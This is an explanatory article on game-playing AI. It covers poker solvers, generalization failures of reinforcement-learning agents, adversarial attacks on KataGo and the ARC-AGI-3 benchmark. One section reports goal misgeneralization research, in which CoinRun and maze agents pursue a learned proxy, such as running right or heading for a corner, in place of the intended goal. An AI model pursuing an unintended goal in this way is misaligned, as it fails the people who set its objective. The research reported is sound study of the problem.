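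Searching deeper from the current position does not solve the problem, because the right play can depend on options that nobody took. Suppose Ann could have sold a worthless hand for £50 before the betting. She would then bluff only if a bluff earned at least £50 on average, so Bob would need to call only a quarter of her bets instead of half, even though the pot and the bet were the same as before. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm (2017) conclude in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that a program cannot solve part of such a game in isolation.

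### Regret matching, by hand

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced a simple way to learn good mixtures in 2000. After each round, the program calculates what every move would have earned against the opponent's actual move and subtracts what it did earn. It adds each difference to a running total, called the regret for that move. As Neller and Lanctot (2013) explain in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, it then plays each move in proportion to its positive regret:

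p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

R⁺(a) is the regret for move a, or zero if that regret is negative, and the sum covers all moves b. If no regret is positive, the program gives every move the same probability.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, two rounds might go like this:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret added after rock loses to paper | 0 | +1 | +2 |
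| Round 2 probabilities | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret added after scissors loses to rock | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 3 probabilities | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In round 1, the program plays rock against paper and earns −1. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 more. The program uses these regrets (0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors) to set its probabilities for round 2, and updates them in the same way after its next loss.

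The program happened to start at the equilibrium, and two rounds moved it away. The probabilities for a single round can keep swinging, but if both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game, their average strategies over many rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium, according to Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture slides, *Game Theory*. The upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

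### Regret at every decision point

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, extends this method to games with many decisions. It keeps a separate set of regrets for each decision point, which in poker is each combination of a player's own cards, the face-up cards and the betting so far.

The program plays both sides, at first randomly. In the version that Libratus used, the program picks one side to update in each practice hand and tries every action at that side's decisions. Suppose it folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, and these actions are worth 0, +40 and −60 chips. The weighted average is 0.5 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = +2. The program adds −2 to the regret for folding, +38 for calling and −62 for raising, and regret matching then sets the new probabilities. CFR also gives more weight to decision points that the cards and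 the opponent's play make more likely.

Keeping regret small at every decision point keeps it small for the whole strategy, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Calculating regret requires knowing what other actions would have won. In self-play, the program knows both hands and both strategies, so it can find this out by replaying a hand with a different action. A record of play isn't enough, because a player who folds at a real table usually doesn't learn what a call would have won.

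In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used CFR to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. The calculation took 4,800 processors 68 days. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so programs for it grouped similar hands and considered only a few bet sizes.

This simplification left large weaknesses. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) found that an opponent designed to probe for weaknesses could win more than 3 big blinds per hand from several leading programs. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

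### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus begins with a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. From the third of the four betting rounds, it builds and solves a more detailed version of the remaining game, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. To connect this part to the rest of the game, it gives the opponent an imaginary choice, for each hand they might hold, between playing on and taking the amount that hand is worth under the blueprint. A solution that accounts for this choice leaves the opponent roughly no better off with any hand than under the blueprint.

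Brown and Sandholm tested this on poker games small enough to measure exactly. In one game, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Solving the last round in isolation raised it to 397, while the safer method reduced it to 10. In another game, solving in isolation did better than the safer method, with 5.5 against 22.6, but it doesn't guarantee against a large increase like the one in the first game.

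If an opponent makes a bet that is missing from the detailed version, Libratus adds the bet and solves again. In another small game, exploitability was 119 with this method and 1,465 with rounding the bet to one already on the list. Overnight, Libratus also calculated responses to some of the opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most.

DeepStack solves a new, limited part of the game at every decision instead of relying on a blueprint strategy computed in advance. Where the search stops, a neural network uses the pot, the face-up cards and the probability of each hand that either player might hold to estimate a value for each of those hands. This is practical because there are only 1,326 possible two-card hands.

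Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six players, uses a method that needs less computation, based on *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Where the search stops, each player can play the rest of the hand using the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided plan, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scores badly because an opponent can switch to a better reply. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold before playing the one it has.

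### The matches against professionals

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin per hand | Uncertainty | Computing for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | ± 40 (95% interval) | 175 core-years, plus half a year on a graphics processor |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 | about 1,700 core-years |
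| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | standard error 25 | 1.4 core-years, about $144 |
| Pluribus, five copies, 2019 | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | standard error 15 | the same |

The margins are in thousandths of a big blind, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. A core-year is one processor core running for a year. During play, DeepStack ran on one graphics card, Libratus on 100 processors and Pluribus on two.

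Luck makes such matches hard to judge. DeepStack's actual winnings were 492 ± 220 per hand. Its developers subtracted the estimated effect of lucky cards and of the program's own random choices, which gave 486 ± 40. Without this correction, they would have needed about 30 times as many hands to reach the same precision.

DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus, but that doesn't show that it is the stronger program. Brown and Sandholm note that its opponents did not specialise in two-player poker, and that it had not been shown to beat earlier leading programs. Only 11 of the 33 opponents played the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack's lead over the best of those was 70 ± 119, too small to show which was better. Libratus faced specialists and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

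The evidence for Pluribus is good but less conclusive. The 95% interval for its margin against five professionals runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test of whether the program was winning gives p = 0.028. Two professionals also each played against five copies of the program. Darren Elias lost by 40 per hand, with a standard error of 22, and Chris Ferguson lost by 25, with a standard error of 20, which could have been bad luck.

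### What six players change

With six players, CFR may not reach an equilibrium, and even if it did, the equilibrium would no longer protect a player. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the second problem with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a place on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller picks a place from a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

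CFR still guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero, so over the practice games the program does about as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same play. But the guarantee only covers practice against itself, and DORA's results with people in Diplomacy show that such practice can help little with new partners. Pluribus has no guarantee of breaking even against five strangers, particularly if two of them secretly cooperate. The only evidence that it can beat people is its results in the matches.

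### Stratego and other games after poker

*Student of Games* (2021) presented one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The algorithm played chess and Go strongly, beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em, and beat the leading program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which several detectives hunt a mostly hidden fugitive. The paper also proved that the algorithm approaches perfect play with enough computing power and large enough networks.

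Stratego hides far more than poker does. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when that piece fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program could calculate a value for each one as DeepStack does for poker hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached the top three on the internet platform Gravon. The Decoder reported that it won 42 of 50 online games against people, but the best players remained stronger.

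That changed with Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses in a program that could not adapt to him. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

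Self-play with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, training starts with large changes to the policy and a strong penalty for moving away from random play, then gradually reduces both. A separate network learns to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves in each one, and shifts probability towards the moves that do best. It then draws a move at random according to the new probabilities.

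Ataraxos trained on 163 million games for a few thousand dollars, about a 500th of what Sokota and colleagues estimate DeepNash's training cost. Programs using the same techniques beat three top players at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego, and set records for computer play at the cooperative card game Hanabi. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reported the work's publication in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

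Other programs have made similar progress. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which beats the best human players at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) reports that a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the two strongest players of Generals.io, an online strategy game, 189–67 and 32–18. Large amounts of hidden information are therefore no longer a general obstacle to superhuman play, at least where a program can practise in a fast, exact simulator.

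### Is poker a bridge to the real world?

When Pluribus appeared, Fortune (2019) wrote that poker is much closer to most real decisions than chess or Go. John von Neumann, who used poker as an example in his theory of games, gave a similar reason for his interest in it: "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception." Poker adds deception and makes players act without knowing the whole situation, but they all still know which 52 cards are in the deck, how likely each deal is, which bets are legal and how much the pot is worth.

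The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases with measurable odds, whether calculated, as with dice, or estimated from records of many similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to have such odds, and he thought many business decisions were of this kind.

The deal of the cards is a risk in Knight's sense. The opponent's strategy is closer to uncertainty, because no rule determines how often a stranger bluffs. In two-player poker, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy doesn't need to estimate the stranger's habits. Ann's £75 is safe whatever Bob does. But to calculate her strategy, she has to know the odds, the possible replies and the payoffs.

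Suppose she thinks she will have a winning hand half the time, when the true figure is one in five. She still bluffs with half of her worthless hands, so two-thirds of her bets are bluffs. If Bob knows the true odds and always calls, she averages 0.2 × £200 − 0.4 × £100 = £0. With the right odds, she would have bluffed with one worthless hand in eight and been sure of averaging £30. A poker player can work out these odds from the deck, but a company wondering whether a rival has a secret product ready would have to guess them.

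The statistician Leonard Savage raised a related problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Under his theory of rational choice, people list every possible state of the world and every available act, then work out the consequence of each combination. He compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, people apply the theory to a "small world", a version of the decision that leaves out most of the detail. Later writers, including the economist Ken Binmore, use the term for situations where people can consider every possibility in advance.

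In that sense, poker is a small world despite its 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, because the rules cover all of them. A negotiation between two people may involve far fewer steps and still not be a small world, because either side might propose a term the other had never considered, such as deferred payment in the sale of a company.

The early no-limit programs relied on simplified versions of poker that left out some possible bet sizes. These versions were small worlds in Savage's original sense, and the programs responded badly to the missing bets. Libratus could correct this during a hand because the rules of poker determine exactly how an extra $150 changes the pot. There are no equally exact rules for how a new contract clause will affect a business.

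### Uses outside games

Security patrols have been one of the more successful applications of equilibrium methods, though with different algorithms from CFR. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR computes the mixture of schedules that does best against an attacker who watches the patrols before choosing a target. The US air marshals and the Coast Guard later adopted related programs.

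A patrol schedule is a list of options, much like a list of bets, but security staff have to estimate how bad an attack on each target would be. Attacks are also so rare that counting them reveals little about whether the schedules work. In Boston, the Coast Guard instead used teams of mock attackers, who judged that its patrols had become a better deterrent. Their judgment is useful evidence, but much weaker than the results of 120,000 hands of poker.

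CFR itself has had less visible use. Moravčík and colleagues mention that methods that simplify a problem before solving it had shown promise in research on protecting strategic resources and recommending medical treatments. Sandholm founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, that licensed his laboratory's code for solving games. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Strategy Robot had a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, but little is public about its results. In September 2026, Zewe still described negotiation, cybersecurity and military planning as possible future uses of the Stratego methods.

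Auctions are a better match than most business decisions because the organiser writes the rules and most bids are numbers. An online advertising auction takes a fraction of a second, and a large advertiser may enter millions a day. Automated bidders in these auctions adjust their bids with learning rules related to regret matching. They get plenty of practice, but the advertiser still has to estimate what a click is worth, and rivals can change their budgets at any time.

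The most impressive result in negotiation comes from the full version of Diplomacy, in which players make deals in private messages. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which played this version using a language model to write the messages and a planning system related to the one in Diplodocus to choose the moves. Over 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. It could say almost anything to the other players, but players could change the board only through a fixed set of orders, and the number of supply centres decided who won.

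## What happens to game-trained agents when levels, rules or opponents change

Cicero played its 40 games of Diplomacy with unfamiliar people, but the map, orders and scoring were the same as in training. Game-playing programs nearly always have this advantage in matches. For years, researchers who trained programs to play video games also tested each one on the game it had trained on.

### How a high score can hide memorization

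A program overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. People who train image classifiers check for this by keeping some pictures back for the test. In a video game, the equivalent of a picture is a level, meaning one layout of platforms, walls and enemies, and the check is

generalization gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels

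If the test reuses the training levels, the gap between the two averages is zero, whatever the program has learned. In a game that starts the same way every time and involves no chance, a recording of one good player's button presses would also pass the test. A recording works less well in board games, because an opponent's replies soon lead to positions new to the program.

Level generators let researchers properly test a program on new levels. A generator turns a random number into a level, so researchers can train the program on levels from one set of numbers and test it on levels from another.

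### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not seen in training. A character starts at the left end of a level and must pass monsters, saws and pits to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. The OpenAI team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, then played new levels without further training.

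| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The agent trained on only 100 levels had the best results of the six on its own training levels and the worst on new levels.

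These figures are for the better of two network designs. The other, which DeepMind had used for Atari games, completed only 88% of new levels even after training on 16,000. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In random mazes, agents that trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Closing that gap took about 100,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and all helped somewhat. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped most, perhaps because it pushed the agent into situations it would otherwise have avoided.

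The same laboratory extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents the way researchers usually did on Atari games. Each attempt began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to a fixed second level only if it succeeded. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the team then gave them levels in a random order, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

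*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that training on generated levels can overcome overfitting to particular levels, but that agents may then overfit to the generator. Because the generator's levels share certain patterns, such an agent can handle new levels from it and still do badly on one that a person designed.

### Small changes to Atari games

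In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested agents with the paddle moved up by a few pixels. An agent trained on the normal game with A3C, a leading method of the time, averaged 0.6 points. The paper's own system, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.

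This experiment is weaker evidence than people often claim when they cite it as proof that such agents understand nothing about the game. The A3C agent had trained on only 200,000 frames, and the paper doesn't report its score on the normal game, so readers can't tell how many points it lost because the paddle was moved.

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an A3C agent to play Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored 302. They then added a rectangle, a square, some green lines or some diagonals to the background, without changing how the ball and paddle moved. The agent's scores fell to between 0 and 3. Further training on the altered game took at least as long as training a new network from scratch. But when a second network redrew each altered frame to look like the normal game, the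 original agent scored between 300 and 362 with no further training. The agent therefore still had the skill to play Breakout but could not apply it to the altered images.

Agents may do worse in an altered game simply because it is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this possibility by making games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball was flying towards the agent. This should help the agent, but many agents began to miss because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

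About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the normal version and an altered one. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard neural-network agents, lost more than half its score in ten of them. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped well with changed colours, but most still failed when the objects behaved differently.

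The paper's title claims too much. IMPALA stayed above the level of expert human players on average over a larger set of altered games. The human players had also spent years looking at objects and, in many cases, playing other games, whereas each agent had seen only one game. All the agents learned from scratch, so the results do not cover systems built on language models.

### The coin that moved

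In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the normal game, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent avoided pits and monsters as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had learned to go right. Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so no amount of practice on those levels could have favoured one over the other. Going right is also easier to learn, since the agent doesn't have to recognise the coin. Unlike in the boat race, the reward was correct, and the problem was the choice of training levels.

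In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on fixing this fault, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin 59% of the time, but the baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, so the coins it collected were probably ones that lay in its way.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more often if it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, ignoring it on those levels loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9%, of the total reward, but that was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent learned to find the coin anywhere in the level when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth.

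The team produced the same fault in other games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept running to that corner after the cheese was moved. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. Given more keys than chests, it usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

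One of the examples is less clearly a mistake. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. A person with the same training could not have known whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

### How amateurs beat KataGo

In Go the board and the rules stay the same, but the opponent can change. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They used AlphaZero's method, except that their program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

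The first attacker exploited the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count dead stones unless a player has captured them. It left a few dead stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed, the attacker also passed and won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

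The second attacker found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

When KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, enough to make it far stronger than any person, the attacker won 97% of its games. At ten million simulations, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

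People could copy the trick. One member of the team, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

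### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of practice games, initially 0.08%, started from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two more repairs. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness in KataGo and KataGo then practised against that attacker. They also trained a Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, which Wu had suggested might evaluate groups piece by piece and so misjudge a large ring. The table covers only ring attacks.

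| Network under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, newer positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
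| Transformer, no repair | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of its games against the network from the nine rounds at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any single fixed attack is also easy. But each repair covered little more than the rings used in its training. Tseng and colleagues note that, to a person, the new rings look only slightly different and are no harder to defend against. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, Wu confirmed that the later attacks, including the one on the transformer, are still attacks on circular groups.

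The one new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but worked less well against deeper search.

Since the network type is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself will rarely see styles of play it would not choose, even over millions of games. Training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might work better, but nobody in these experiments tried it on Go.

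The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests cannot show whether KataGo's later training has closed the gap. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the table gives little reason to expect that change alone to help. In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any person. Shin Jin-seo, the leading professional, beat it two games to one in 2026, but with a two-stone head start. He apparently won by playing well, without any trick.

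### A method that transfers and a player that transfers

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so its success doesn't show that a trained agent can cope with new rules. The chess network can output only chess moves, so it could not place a stone on a Go board. Likewise, MuZero's results on 57 Atari games came from 57 separately trained agents.

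Blüml and colleagues distinguish an algorithm that can learn many tasks from a trained agent that can cope with changes to its task. AlphaZero is strong evidence for the first kind of generality. Anyone with an exact simulator for a new problem can try the same method on it, but they must train again from scratch. Evidence that a trained agent can cope with change has to come from testing it on something new after training ends.

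In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a generated three-dimensional world in which the landscape, objects, other players and goals all varied. One task might be to bring two objects together, and another to stay out of an opponent's sight. The last generation of agents practised on 3.4 million tasks. They earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, and they played hide and seek and capture the flag well, although neither had been part of their training. Earning some reward is a low standard, but the agents that Gamrian and Goldberg tested could hardly score even in the game they had trained on after its background changed.

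XLand's successor, an agent called AdA, followed in 2023. Its version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many with hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. AdA had several attempts at each new task and remembered the earlier ones. It improved within minutes, about as fast as people did, without any change to its network. It adapted better when its training tasks were more varied. But every test used the same kind of world, with the same physics and simple shapes.

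*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) went further and tested an agent in commercial games it had not trained on. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini, trained further, mostly on recordings of people following instructions in three research environments and seven commercial games. It sees the screen as a player would and writes out its key presses and mouse movements as text. Because every game uses the same keyboard and mouse, the agent can at least start playing a new game, which AlphaZero's trained players could not.

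The team measured SIMA 2's performance on 50 Minecraft tasks and in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. They also tried it in The Gunk, a story-based adventure, and in realistic scenes generated by the world model Genie 3. They report that SIMA 2 carried out non-trivial tasks in these unfamiliar places. In a new game, it could also keep learning without human players, while one Gemini model proposed tasks and another judged its attempts.

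How new these games were to SIMA 2 is debatable. The internet is full of writing about Minecraft, and the team says the Minecraft test shows how far SIMA 2 can draw on what Gemini already knows. ASKA is a fairer test because it only came out in June 2024. But one of the training games, Valheim, is also about Vikings who gather wood and build houses, and the team notes that ASKA needs many of the same skills as the training games. Games that don't state their rules, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, are harder to prepare for.

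Still, this is a real change from the agents of 2017 and 2018, which each learned from one game and failed when someone drew lines on the screen. The SIMA team attributes much of the change to pretraining on text, images and video from the internet. That seems right, although SIMA 2 also had a far larger network and many more training games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The small language model that got better at unfamiliar games by training on written records of board-game search also supports this explanation, since it too had learned from text first.

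### Which variety helps

Lack of practice explains little of this. KataGo played many millions of games and still misjudged a shape that a beginner can learn to watch for. Agents seem to learn to handle whatever varies in training and to rely on the rest staying the same. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained on up to 100,000 levels with different pits and monsters, and they learned to handle new ones. But the coin was always in the same place, so they did not learn to look for it.

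Varying one thing at a time may not be enough either. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a training method for two-player games that chooses the level and the opponent together. It looks for the pairs where the agent scores furthest below what it could have scored. The pair with the largest shortfall is often not the hardest level combined with the hardest opponent, so a method that picked each separately could miss it.

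Whether training in games produces an adaptable agent therefore depends on how varied the training is. A single game with fixed levels produces a specialist, while millions of generated tasks, or ten games in addition to a large part of the internet, produce a more adaptable agent. One advantage of games is that their designers can list everything that might vary and have a generator vary it. Langosco and colleagues needed to move the coin in only one level in fifty, but they knew that the coin had to move. In an open-ended domain nobody has a complete list of what may change, so the practical alternative is to train on material so broad that much of what matters varies without anyone planning it.

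## Games whose rules are not stated

When a system trained on much of the internet does well at a task, it is hard to know whether it adapted to something new or had been trained on something similar. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, addressed this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

### Why skill is a poor measure

Chollet argued that developers can buy skill at any fixed task. They can build in knowledge, as the programmers of Deep Blue did, or supply more practice, as self-play does. A program that stores the best move for every position in noughts and crosses plays perfectly and has no ability to learn. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weightings, his formula is roughly:

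intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

The difficulty of generalizing is roughly how much of a task's solution goes beyond what already worked in training. This difficulty is zero for the program with the stored moves, so the program scores zero however well it plays. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, the one that needed fewer practice games scores higher.

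Someone who only wants a strong Go program has little reason to care how efficiently it learns. Efficiency matters when practice is expensive, as it is in drug trials. But Chollet defined the terms of his formula using the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No computer can calculate that length in general, so a practical test has to use a simpler measure.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

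Chollet's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, believes that leading models learned to solve them partly by training on very similar puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its third benchmark, cites a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the code.

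The new benchmark, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's studio made by hand. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A level ends when the player reaches its goal, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

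The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The only prior knowledge a player needs is basic, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a contest. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

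Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

The score for a completed level is

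level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level at their first attempt. In the technical report's example, a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, so the system scores (10/100)² = 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between them. In official tests, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, which means that a completed level scores at least 4%.

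Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a system matches people on level 1, uses twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4:

game score = (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

A system that beats the human figure gets a small bonus, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed (6/15, or 40%, in this example). A total near 100% therefore requires finishing almost every level about as efficiently as people do.

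### From below 1% to 100%

These are official 2026 scores on the hidden games. In the standard setup, every model receives the same short prompt and can carry forward only what it writes in its replies. The other setup adds memory features that the model's provider offers its customers.

| Model | Month | Standard setup | With provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
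| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% (setup not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The two GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the autumn models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores without naming the setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard scores and confirms that the higher scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came from runs with memory features. Fable 5.2's 97.7% probably did too, since it scored 81.2% in the standard setup.

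Many other current models score much lower. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10.1% in September and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% in October.

### What the earlier models got wrong

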